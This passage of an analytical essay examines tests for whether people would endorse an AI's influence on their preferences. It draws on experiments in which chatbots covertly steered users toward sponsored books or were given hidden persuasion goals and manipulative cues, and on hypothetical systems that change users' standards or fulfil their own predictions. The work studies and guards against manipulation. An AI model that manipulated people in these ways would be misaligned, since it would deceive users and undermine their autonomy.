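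The privileged cognitive state is a formal version of the idealized person. Carroll and colleagues include here methods that correct for cognitive biases, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A privileged judge has an advantage over the final Bob because the system can't get a better verdict by changing the judge's mind. But someone has to choose the judge, and we can't consult a version of Bob that no real person could become. Choosing a judge also doesn't protect the actual person from change. If we privilege the ambitious Derek, the system will still turn him into the unhappy Derek.

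Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing a single judge. A policy qualifies only if every reachable self finds it at least as good as having the system do nothing. Among those policies, the system picks one that can't be made better for one self without being made worse for another. Under the other seven objectives, some self may end up worse off than if the system had never existed.

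ParetoUD protects Bob, since the original Bob would veto any conspiracy theory. But it also gives a veto to versions of Bob who would exist only if the system created them. Suppose the system could correct a false rumour that Bob has heard. The original Bob would welcome this, but a conspiracy theorist might prefer to be left alone. Because the system could turn Bob into that conspiracy theorist, it must withhold the correction, even if it never intends to convert him.

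### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues test whether the earlier person should have the last word, as Bob's case might suggest, by keeping the numbers and changing the story. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates each nudge −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge energizes her, and she then rates nudges 100 and being left alone −100. If the trainer stops, she becomes tired again.

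Many people who would condemn Bob's conversion would approve of nudging Diana. Others would say she may have good reasons to rest and that the trainer should respect them. But a formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities of change gives the same result for both cases, so anyone who judges them differently needs a reason beyond those numbers.

Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model could include whatever makes the cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false or that Diana had asked for a trainer. But deciding which facts to include requires a view about which influences are legitimate. This problem goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that we can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone. Here we know exactly what every possible Bob wants, but not which Bob to follow.

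The model scores actions but has no direct way to express what people think of being changed, which the reflective endorsement test needs. In the model, Mara can't accept the warranty and separately object to how the assistant changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people could also score the move from one cognitive state to another. That would let Bob object to the method of his conversion, but the influenced Bob might give the method a high score too.

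### Can other constraints protect endorsement?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider ParetoUD too cautious, because inaction always qualifies and would often be the only recommendation. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should decide which influences to allow. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, while obeying five constraints. One is reflective endorsement:

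D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happened over the period, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back. Dissatisfaction is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The designer chooses ε, the amount of dissatisfaction to allow.

This constraint is useful against influences that people come to regret. An assistant that keeps Mara shopping late into the night fails if she is sorry a month later. The constraint also allows experiences that she dislikes at the time but later values. But the influenced Bob has no regrets, so his conversion passes even if ε is zero. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead ask for endorsement over a longer period, but that would help only if the period included some time when Bob still objected.

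Their other four constraints fix some of this weakness. Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. It protects Mara from an assistant that tempts her to spend money she is saving for her daughter. But it gives Bob little protection from a thorough conversion, since he has no conflict left once his wants and values all favour conspiracy theories. The constraint adds up conflict over time, so a system that converted him quickly and completely could score better on it than one that left him torn.

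Bounded influence is more helpful because it doesn't depend on how Bob feels afterwards. It limits how far, and how fast, his preferences may depart from those he would have had under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. A strict limit would prevent his conversion. It would also stop Diana's trainer if we measured both changes the same way, because it limits the size of a change regardless of its merit. Kanwal and Tran allow different baselines for different settings. In education, the baseline might be what a human tutor would do.

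The formula for bounded influence also misses some kinds of influence, because it compares average preferences. Suppose Bob has no opinion about a new tax, and a system is equally likely to make him a fervent supporter or a fervent opponent. On average his opinion hasn't moved, so the measured influence is zero, although he is certain to end up with an extreme view. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

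Epistemic integrity offers Bob the best protection. It requires that a system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. False conspiracy theories would fail this requirement, however grateful he was for them. The assistant's vivid story would also fail if it moved Mara's estimate further from what the evidence supported. But like any objective standard, the constraint needs a standard of evidence from outside the person. It also wouldn't rule out a photograph that made Mara dread a failure more without changing her estimate of the odds.

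The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. This could protect Bob while he is undecided. But once he is a committed conspiracy theorist, his preferences may be very easy to predict, and the system then has less reason to be cautious.

So Kanwal and Tran's framework could well prevent Bob's conversion. But the protection would come mostly from factual accuracy and from limits on change, which someone other than the final Bob has to set. Kanwal and Tran describe their constraints as only one possible set and leave the baseline and the limits open. They also warn that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is a poor guide when that development involves addiction or violence.

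### People who defend answers they never gave

Bob is imaginary, and real influence may be less effective than the influence in his example. Experiments on choice blindness give some evidence of how easily real people endorse a view that someone else gave them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues first demonstrated choice blindness in 2005. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. Many gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected.

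Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick during a close general election in Sweden. They asked participants how they intended to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They then used sleight of hand to change the survey answers to fit the opposing side. They asked participants to explain the altered answers, summarized the overall result and asked again how they would vote. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the altered summary of their political views. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* describes similar reversals of moral attitudes, produced by a survey form that changed people's answers after they had given them.

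These participants could explain views that the researchers had given them minutes earlier, though we often take such explanations as a sign that people reached a view by reasoning. Their mistake in thinking the views were their own was partly reasonable, since people usually have good grounds to think they gave the answers on their own survey form. The researchers also hid what they had done, whereas a reflective endorsement test requires people to know how an influence worked. The experiments therefore count more against asking people for their reasons than against the full test.

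The effects on later attitudes vary. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback about their survey answers made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily". This probably happens because people work out what they think partly from what they appear to have said. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found that some political attitudes altered in this way were still different a week later, and that the change was larger in people who had given arguments for the altered answers. Asking someone to reflect can therefore strengthen a view that an influencer has planted, if the person spends the time defending it.

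An experiment in Argentina had weaker effects. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Asking people how sure they are might therefore help reveal endorsement that someone else has produced, but it wouldn't be enough to identify individual cases, since people are often unsure of views they formed themselves.

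### People who learned that an AI had steered them

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to the full test because they told people about the influence and then let them reconsider. They asked 2,012 people who often read eBooks to choose a book from a large catalogue, a fifth of which they had randomly designated as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and 22.4% picked a sponsored book. Others talked to an AI model instructed to persuade them to choose sponsored books, and 61.2% did. Fewer than one in four of this second group reported noticing any bias.

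Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition. Afterward, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Change in the share keeping their book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
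| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | About −5 points |
| Chat, model persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, model persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | About −5 points |

A five-point drop is small. If 35 people in 100 had kept their book before the explanation, about 30 would have kept it afterwards. Most of those who valued their book at more than a dollar still did after learning that a chatbot might have steered them to it.

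People largely stood by their choices when they knew the truth, which shows that they liked the books but gives little reason to think these suited them better than ones they would have found without the chatbot's persuasion. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random. If they had sponsored different ones, many of the same readers would presumably have picked those and been just as content.

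The choice between the book and the dollar also measures only whether participants approved of the outcome. A reader could resent the chatbot and still want the novel, just as Mara resents the assistant and keeps her warranty. To find out whether participants endorsed the process, the researchers would have had to ask them whether they would let a chatbot choose for them like this again.

An influencer might be able to manipulate even the answer to that question. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines an AI system that changes its users' views about what counts as manipulation. The users come to think that a system may legitimately influence them covertly, bypass their reason and try to get them to make mistakes. Telling them exactly how the system influenced them wouldn't help, because they would approve. This system changes the standard by which its users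 judge all such systems, not just their taste in news, as Bob's did.

Klenk argues that designers and regulators shouldn't simply revise their theory of manipulation to match what such users think, although how much weight users' opinions should have is an open question. On the view Klenk prefers, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and a wish to reveal reasons to the person doesn't explain why the influencer chose that method. A system can't escape that charge by changing its users' opinions. But Klenk acknowledges that we still need to specify what revealing reasons involves, and people who disagree about Mara's vivid story will disagree about that too.

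### Defences and where they fail

Requiring approval before and after the influence would protect Bob, because the original Bob objects. The requirement is less effective against gradual change. Suppose we rate his belief in conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. He is willing to read anything up to two points above his current view, and each time he adopts the view he reads and is glad he did. A system can then move him from 0 to 10 in five steps. He approves of each step beforehand and afterwards, although at the start he would have been horrified to learn where they led.

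We could prevent this by asking the original Bob about the whole sequence, but that would also rule out welcome changes that he would have opposed at the start. His answer would also be less reliable if the influencer had already begun to influence him by then, as it may have if Bob has used the same assistant since childhood.

The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a different defence, which he called the critical theory principle. Williams thought that a legitimate state must be able to justify its power to each of its subjects, but he noticed that subjects may accept a justification only because the state has taught them to. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015) quotes his remark that people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise". Under his principle, acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the power being justified. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism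 and power loop*, explains that Williams turned this into the question of whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they hadn't been subject to force.

The principle works well for a citizen who supports the government only because its schools and television stations indoctrinated her. It would also discount the influenced Bob's approval. That wouldn't show that the system wronged him, but his happiness would no longer count as a defense of the system.

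Williams was concerned with coercive power, so his principle is hard to apply beyond the state, to a chatbot that doesn't usually coerce anyone. If we drop the word "coercive", we discount too much. A statistics teacher produces her students' respect for statistics, which they might never have acquired without her, but their approval of her course still has some value. A better question is whether the students would also have been convinced by the same evidence in a book by someone with no influence over them. They probably would, whereas Bob might have found the same conspiracy theories ridiculous in such a book. But this version assumes that evidence is a good way to produce approval and that pressure or repetition isn't, so it relies on part of the distinction between reasoning and bias that the test was meant to draw.

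Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle discounts too much even in politics. Some people may accept a state because its power over others is part of their identity. Citizens who take pride in their country's control of a distant territory might be an example. The principle discounts their acceptance because the state's power produced it. Yet the state hasn't coerced or indoctrinated these citizens, and Aytac concludes that their acceptance needn't show that the state dominates them. The state may still treat the people in the territory badly, but that is a separate complaint.

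Another defence is to have people reflect away from the influencer. Suppose the assistant keeps telling Mara, in a warm and confident voice, that sensible parents buy the warranty. If she closes the app and talks it over with her sister, she may quickly see that this was flattery. This precaution works badly if the assistant has already changed whom she trusts. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how such systems might develop, describes an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user also believes it about things she can't check. She lets it summarize and filter her news. When this user reflects on her own, she has only the facts the assistant selected for her, and she may distrust anyone who contradicts it.

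A delay is the simplest defence, and it works against influences that fade. Bob returns to his original state once the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, so if we wait before asking, he will condemn what it did. But Diana's case has the same mathematics. If we wait before asking her about the trainer, she will be tired again and will object to a nudge that she was glad of an hour earlier. After a delay, people judge from whichever state they return to when left alone, and that state isn't always the wiser one. People also forget good evidence. Mara may remember the repair records perfectly on Monday and have only a vague worry about laptops by the end of the month.

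Waiting doesn't help if the influence never stops. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that a system doesn't need to persuade people permanently if it becomes the source they trust most and brings them back before the effect wears off. An assistant that Mara uses every day can do this without special effort. A month's delay protects her only if the assistant is silent during that month and she can still find a source that it hasn't taught her to distrust.

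## Can the tests be applied to AI systems now in use?

Tarsney chose semi-ideal conditions that real people could be in, so researchers can in principle test an AI system by experiment. Tarsney describes comparing what people believe or choose before they use the system, what they believe or choose afterwards, and what they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can arrange. To study misuse, researchers could also instruct the system to deceive people, or ask it to persuade them without telling it to be honest.

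Suppose researchers test Mara's shopping assistant this way. Customers initially put the chance of failure at 20% on average. Those who talk to the assistant then say 45%, while those who get the repair records and a free weekend say 15%. The assistant has moved the average from 5 points above this considered estimate to 30 points above it.

It is hard to get all three figures from the same customers. If they read the records after talking to the assistant, its story may affect how they interpret the records. If they read the records first, the assistant may have little left to change. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning some customers to the assistant and others to the records, but then they learn only how the groups differ on average, not what any one customer would have concluded.

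Tarsney thinks this kind of evaluation is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". A general verdict on one model would need many people and a wide range of questions, which would take at least thousands of hours of human work. For example, if 400 customers each spent five hours on the repair records, a single question about laptops would take 2,000 hours. The model that researchers test may also differ from the one people use. Companies and political campaigns can cheaply fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), which can make a trustworthy model misleading.

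### Using reflection that has already happened

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) avoided much of this cost by comparing AI influence with the results of earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organizers survey a random sample of citizens about policy proposals before and after they deliberate. Between the surveys, participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and can question experts who disagree. This comes fairly close to Tarsney's conditions, although participants see only a selection of the available information and may influence one another.

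Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of AI chatbots. For their own experiment, they recruited 4,088 other Americans and asked each to rate proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. About three-quarters then discussed that topic with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and nobody told the models to persuade anyone. The other participants, a control group, talked to a model about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

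Among people who discussed policy, individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so a move from 5 to 6 counts the same as a move from 5 to 4. About 44% of these participants said the conversation had changed their views.

Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change on each proposal and found that support tended to rise or fall on the same proposals as in the deliberative polls, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong by chance if there were none. The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the similar changes. But the control group was only about a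 third the size of the other group, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

A strong association also wouldn't mean that the models changed people's views by the right amount. Suppose deliberation raised support for three proposals by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, and a chatbot raised it by 1, 2 and 3 points. The two sets of changes would be perfectly correlated, even though the chatbot's were ten times as large.

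### From average shifts to individual people

Even if the average shifts had matched exactly, the models could have moved the wrong people. Suppose 100 people initially rate a proposal 5. If they took part in a deliberative poll, half would move to 7 and half would stay at 5. A chatbot instead leaves the first half at 5 and moves the second half to 7. The average rises by one point either way, but everyone who talked to the chatbot ends up two points from the view they would have reached by deliberating.

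Hewitt and colleagues partly address this by grouping people by political party or by their initial opinions. The association remained significant, which makes a large mismatch between groups less likely, but people within each group could still differ from one another.

One of their results suggests that some individuals did move differently. The deliberative polls had reduced the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of people's opinions on the political questions by 0.13 points. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The increase was significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the AI conversations (an increase of 0.03, p = 0.71).

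Suppose two voters start at 3 and 7. Deliberation would move them to 4.5 and 6.5, while a chatbot leaves the first at 3 and moves the second to 8. Their average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but the chatbot has moved the second voter away from the view she would have reached by deliberating and hasn't brought the first any closer to his. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the lack of depolarization, since a model may agree with people more readily than a political opponent would, but they didn't test this.

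The polls are also an imperfect substitute for each person's own reflection. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say they must assume that opinions in the polls changed mainly because of good influences, such as new information and discussion, and that another random sample would have changed in broadly similar ways. Experts chose the briefing materials, and no selection is completely neutral. All the participants were Americans, and Kroner Dale and colleagues note that other traditions may differ on which influences are desirable. Old polls also become unreliable as circumstances change, so the paper leaves out immigration.

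The benchmark also doesn't show how a model changed people's minds. A model could give people faulty arguments or only one side of the case and still move them in the same direction as deliberation. It could also give them better information than the poll's organizers did and move them in the opposite direction. For these reasons, the three researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and they don't consider a perfect correlation the goal. They treat a zero or, especially, a negative correlation as a reason to investigate.

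The benchmark is useful for screening new models. If a model moved people away from the conclusions they would reach by deliberating on most proposals, someone should find out why. But a model that passes could still have influenced many people in ways they wouldn't endorse.

### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as turning participants against a policy. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Another language model then checked the conversations about public policy for eight "manipulative cues", including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

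At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. But the extra cues didn't produce more change on public policy. Both versions of the model were more effective than one-sided information cards on most of the measures, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. The measures included beliefs and also actions, such as signing a petition or donating part of a bonus to a campaign group that participants didn't know the researchers had invented.

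People were less likely to change their beliefs or act in the intended way when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it had cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned other people. These are correlations. Appeals to fear may have put people off, or the model may have used them because people were already resisting.

A cue count is useful because it can detect failed attempts at manipulation. It also doesn't depend on the victim's opinion, so a system can't improve its score by winning people over. But it classifies messages by type, and the same type of message can appeal to good reasoning in one case and exploit an error in another. If a technician warns Mara that her battery could catch fire, she may be frightened and also right to stop using the laptop. A calm message with none of the listed cues could still mislead her by leaving out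 the repair records.

### What an endorsement question would add

At the end of Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, participants watched a video and read a text explaining the study, and then had to pass a quiz about it. By then they knew much of what a reflective endorsement test requires them to know, so researchers could ask whether each person still held their new view and whether they would be willing to let an assistant influence them that way again. Salvi and colleagues tested only something like the first of these questions.

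The answers to the second question would help researchers interpret the cues.

| | The person would accept this influence again | The person would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue found** | Perhaps a fair warning, or approval that the model produced | Strong evidence of manipulation |
| **No cue found** | Probably ordinary persuasion | Perhaps a technique that the list leaves out, or a truth the person didn't want to hear |

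People might also reject the influence just because they are embarrassed at being fooled. Researchers could check for this by asking the same question of the people who read the information cards, which were also one-sided. If 40% of people rejected the chatbot's influence and 38% rejected the cards' influence, most of the objections would have little to do with the chatbot. If far more people objected to one model than to another with the same goal, that would be a better reason for concern than the size of the change in belief.

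Ratings of the conversation can't replace such a question, because a person can enjoy a conversation without knowing how it affected them or approving of the effect. Hewitt and colleagues' participants rated GPT-5 lower than other models on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable it was, yet the six models changed people's views to a similar extent.

### Endorsement as an instruction to a model

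Researchers can question a few thousand participants but can't follow up every conversation people have with a chatbot. A developer can instead tell the model to apply the test itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, does this for one kind of influence, people's reliance on the model. It says that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may endorse relying on Claude if they have no wish to learn how to write it, but may not if they have said they want to improve their own programming.

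The document uses other standards for deception and manipulation. It defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening, and manipulation as using illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. To follow that rule, Claude must itself distinguish reasoning from bias.

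Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this line can be complicated and offer a rule of thumb. It is a warning sign if Claude tries to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or in a way it expects the person would be upset to learn about. The assistant that searched 100,000 reviews for a frightening story would probably meet both conditions. The rule is less useful for someone such as the influenced Bob, who has come to like being manipulated and so wouldn't be upset. It could also raise a false alarm if the model confused Mara's anger at the bank records with anger at how her accountant had persuaded her. These would be serious faults in a definition of manipulation, but they matter less in a warning sign that prompts the model to reconsider.

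All these rules require the model to guess what the person would say. Suppose Mara asks Claude to plan her household budget every month. If she once said she wanted to get better with money, Claude has good evidence she would object to depending on it. If she has said nothing, Claude can only go by what people like her usually want, and it may have very little information about her. She might be content to hand over a tedious job, or she might be dismayed to find after two years that she can no longer do it herself.

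The model could ask Mara what she wants. Askell and colleagues want Claude to seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but the model must first detect the ambiguity, and Mara would soon tire of a question before every budget. A reasonable compromise would be to ask her once, after a few months, whether she would like to learn to make the budgets herself, and to use her answer instead of guessing.

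The developer also has a financial interest in this guess. The document describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, and a company that sells access to a model can profit when people rely on it more. Askell and colleagues explicitly reject designing Claude to maximize engagement. Even so, if the model overestimated how often people would endorse relying on it, the error would tend to increase revenue, and few users would complain about a dependence they hadn't noticed. Anthropic could check for this error by asking a random sample of heavy users whether they endorse their reliance and comparing their answers with the model's predictions.

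The web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals, so the instruction is evidence of the company's intentions, not of its models' behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues cite documents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that refer to manipulation or related ideas. But a developer can prohibit manipulation without an endorsement test, for example by listing forbidden techniques.

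### Predicting what people would conclude

Researchers have tried to make such guesses more systematic. Tarsney describes 2018 work by Owain Evans and colleagues that explored using AI to predict the results of extended human reflection, including in a political fact-checking task. Because careful judgements take longer to make, they combined a small number of them with many quick ones. If quick and careful answers differ in a regular way, a system may learn to predict the careful answer from the quick one.

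A high accuracy score can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 people keep their first answer after a weekend's thought. A system that always predicts no change will be right 80% of the time, but it will miss all 20 people who changed their minds, who are the people we need the test for. Researchers should therefore report separately how well a system predicts changes. They should also allow for people's inconsistency, since no system could perfectly predict answers as variable as those of Benjamin and colleagues' students.

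A newer approach uses language models to simulate people. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to have simulated users talk to each new model in place of human participants. They would check the simulation against data from human experiments, and run a new human experiment only when the simulated results looked unusual. This would make testing much cheaper. But if a trick worked on real people and not on the simulated users, the results would look normal and nobody would run the human experiment. Testing a few randomly chosen models on people, whatever the simulated results, would give researchers a chance to discover such failures.

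Simulated conversations can differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. When Akbulut and colleagues simulated dialogues, manipulative cues appeared more often than in conversations with real participants, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently.

Another difficulty with simulated deliberation is that AI agents might change their answers because they are told to update them, much as people may revise their choices to please an experimenter. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), agents rate a series of considerations and rank some policy preferences before and after a discussion. For the second survey, each agent receives the transcript, its earlier answers and an instruction to "update" its ratings and rankings based on the deliberation. To test whether the instruction causes the changes, researchers could give some agents the same prompt with a transcript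 about an unrelated subject.

Only people who have actually reflected can show whether predictions of their considered views are right, however well the simulated users imitate people's present opinions. So prediction can reduce the human reflection that Tarsney's plan requires, but it can't replace all of it.

### When the predictor is also the influencer

The guess is least trustworthy when the system making it also influences the person. If the shopping assistant predicts that Mara will approve of its story, it can make the prediction come true by influencing her until she does. If a developer rewarded the assistant whenever its predictions matched what customers said a month later, it could get a perfect score by learning what customers think or by making them all think the same thing. To avoid rewarding the second strategy, the developer would have to compare the predictions with the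 views of similar customers who had reflected without using the assistant.

In 2021, Evans and colleagues suggested that users could ask an AI system whether a day of independent research would significantly change their minds. The answer might expose a misleading statement if the system reliably avoids saying things it should know are false. Tarsney, who cites this proposal, objects that people can't question an advert, that unwary users won't think to ask, and that a capable system could discourage the right questions or find answers that mislead without being plainly false.

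Tarsney would rather give the job to a separate "defensive system", an AI trained to detect misleading statements and add the missing context. When the assistant told its story, the defensive system might show Mara the repair records. Developers could train such a system by rewarding comments that move people towards the views others reached after sustained inquiry. This would still require careful human reflection, but only about once for each generation of AI systems. Developers could also ask people to investigate a statement and then score the system's comments on it.

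The first method shares a weakness with DeliberationBench. If developers reward a defensive system only for the conclusions people reach, it may learn to produce those conclusions by hiding inconvenient evidence. The second method is safer because an evaluator who has studied the evidence can notice what the system left out.

The defensive system would also influence Mara, so someone would have to check it too. Tarsney thinks governments should require such systems only with very strong assurances that their training is politically neutral, for instance because the human feedback comes from a random sample of the population. Otherwise, companies could adopt them voluntarily, or charities could offer them as browser plug-ins.

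Using a model from another company would remove some conflicts of interest, but the second model could make the same mistakes as the first. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models, each from a different developer, changed people's views. If a shop's assistant and the system checking it both give too much weight to vivid stories, both may predict that Mara would endorse her estimate of 60%. A few customers who had spent a weekend studying the repair records could show that both systems were wrong.
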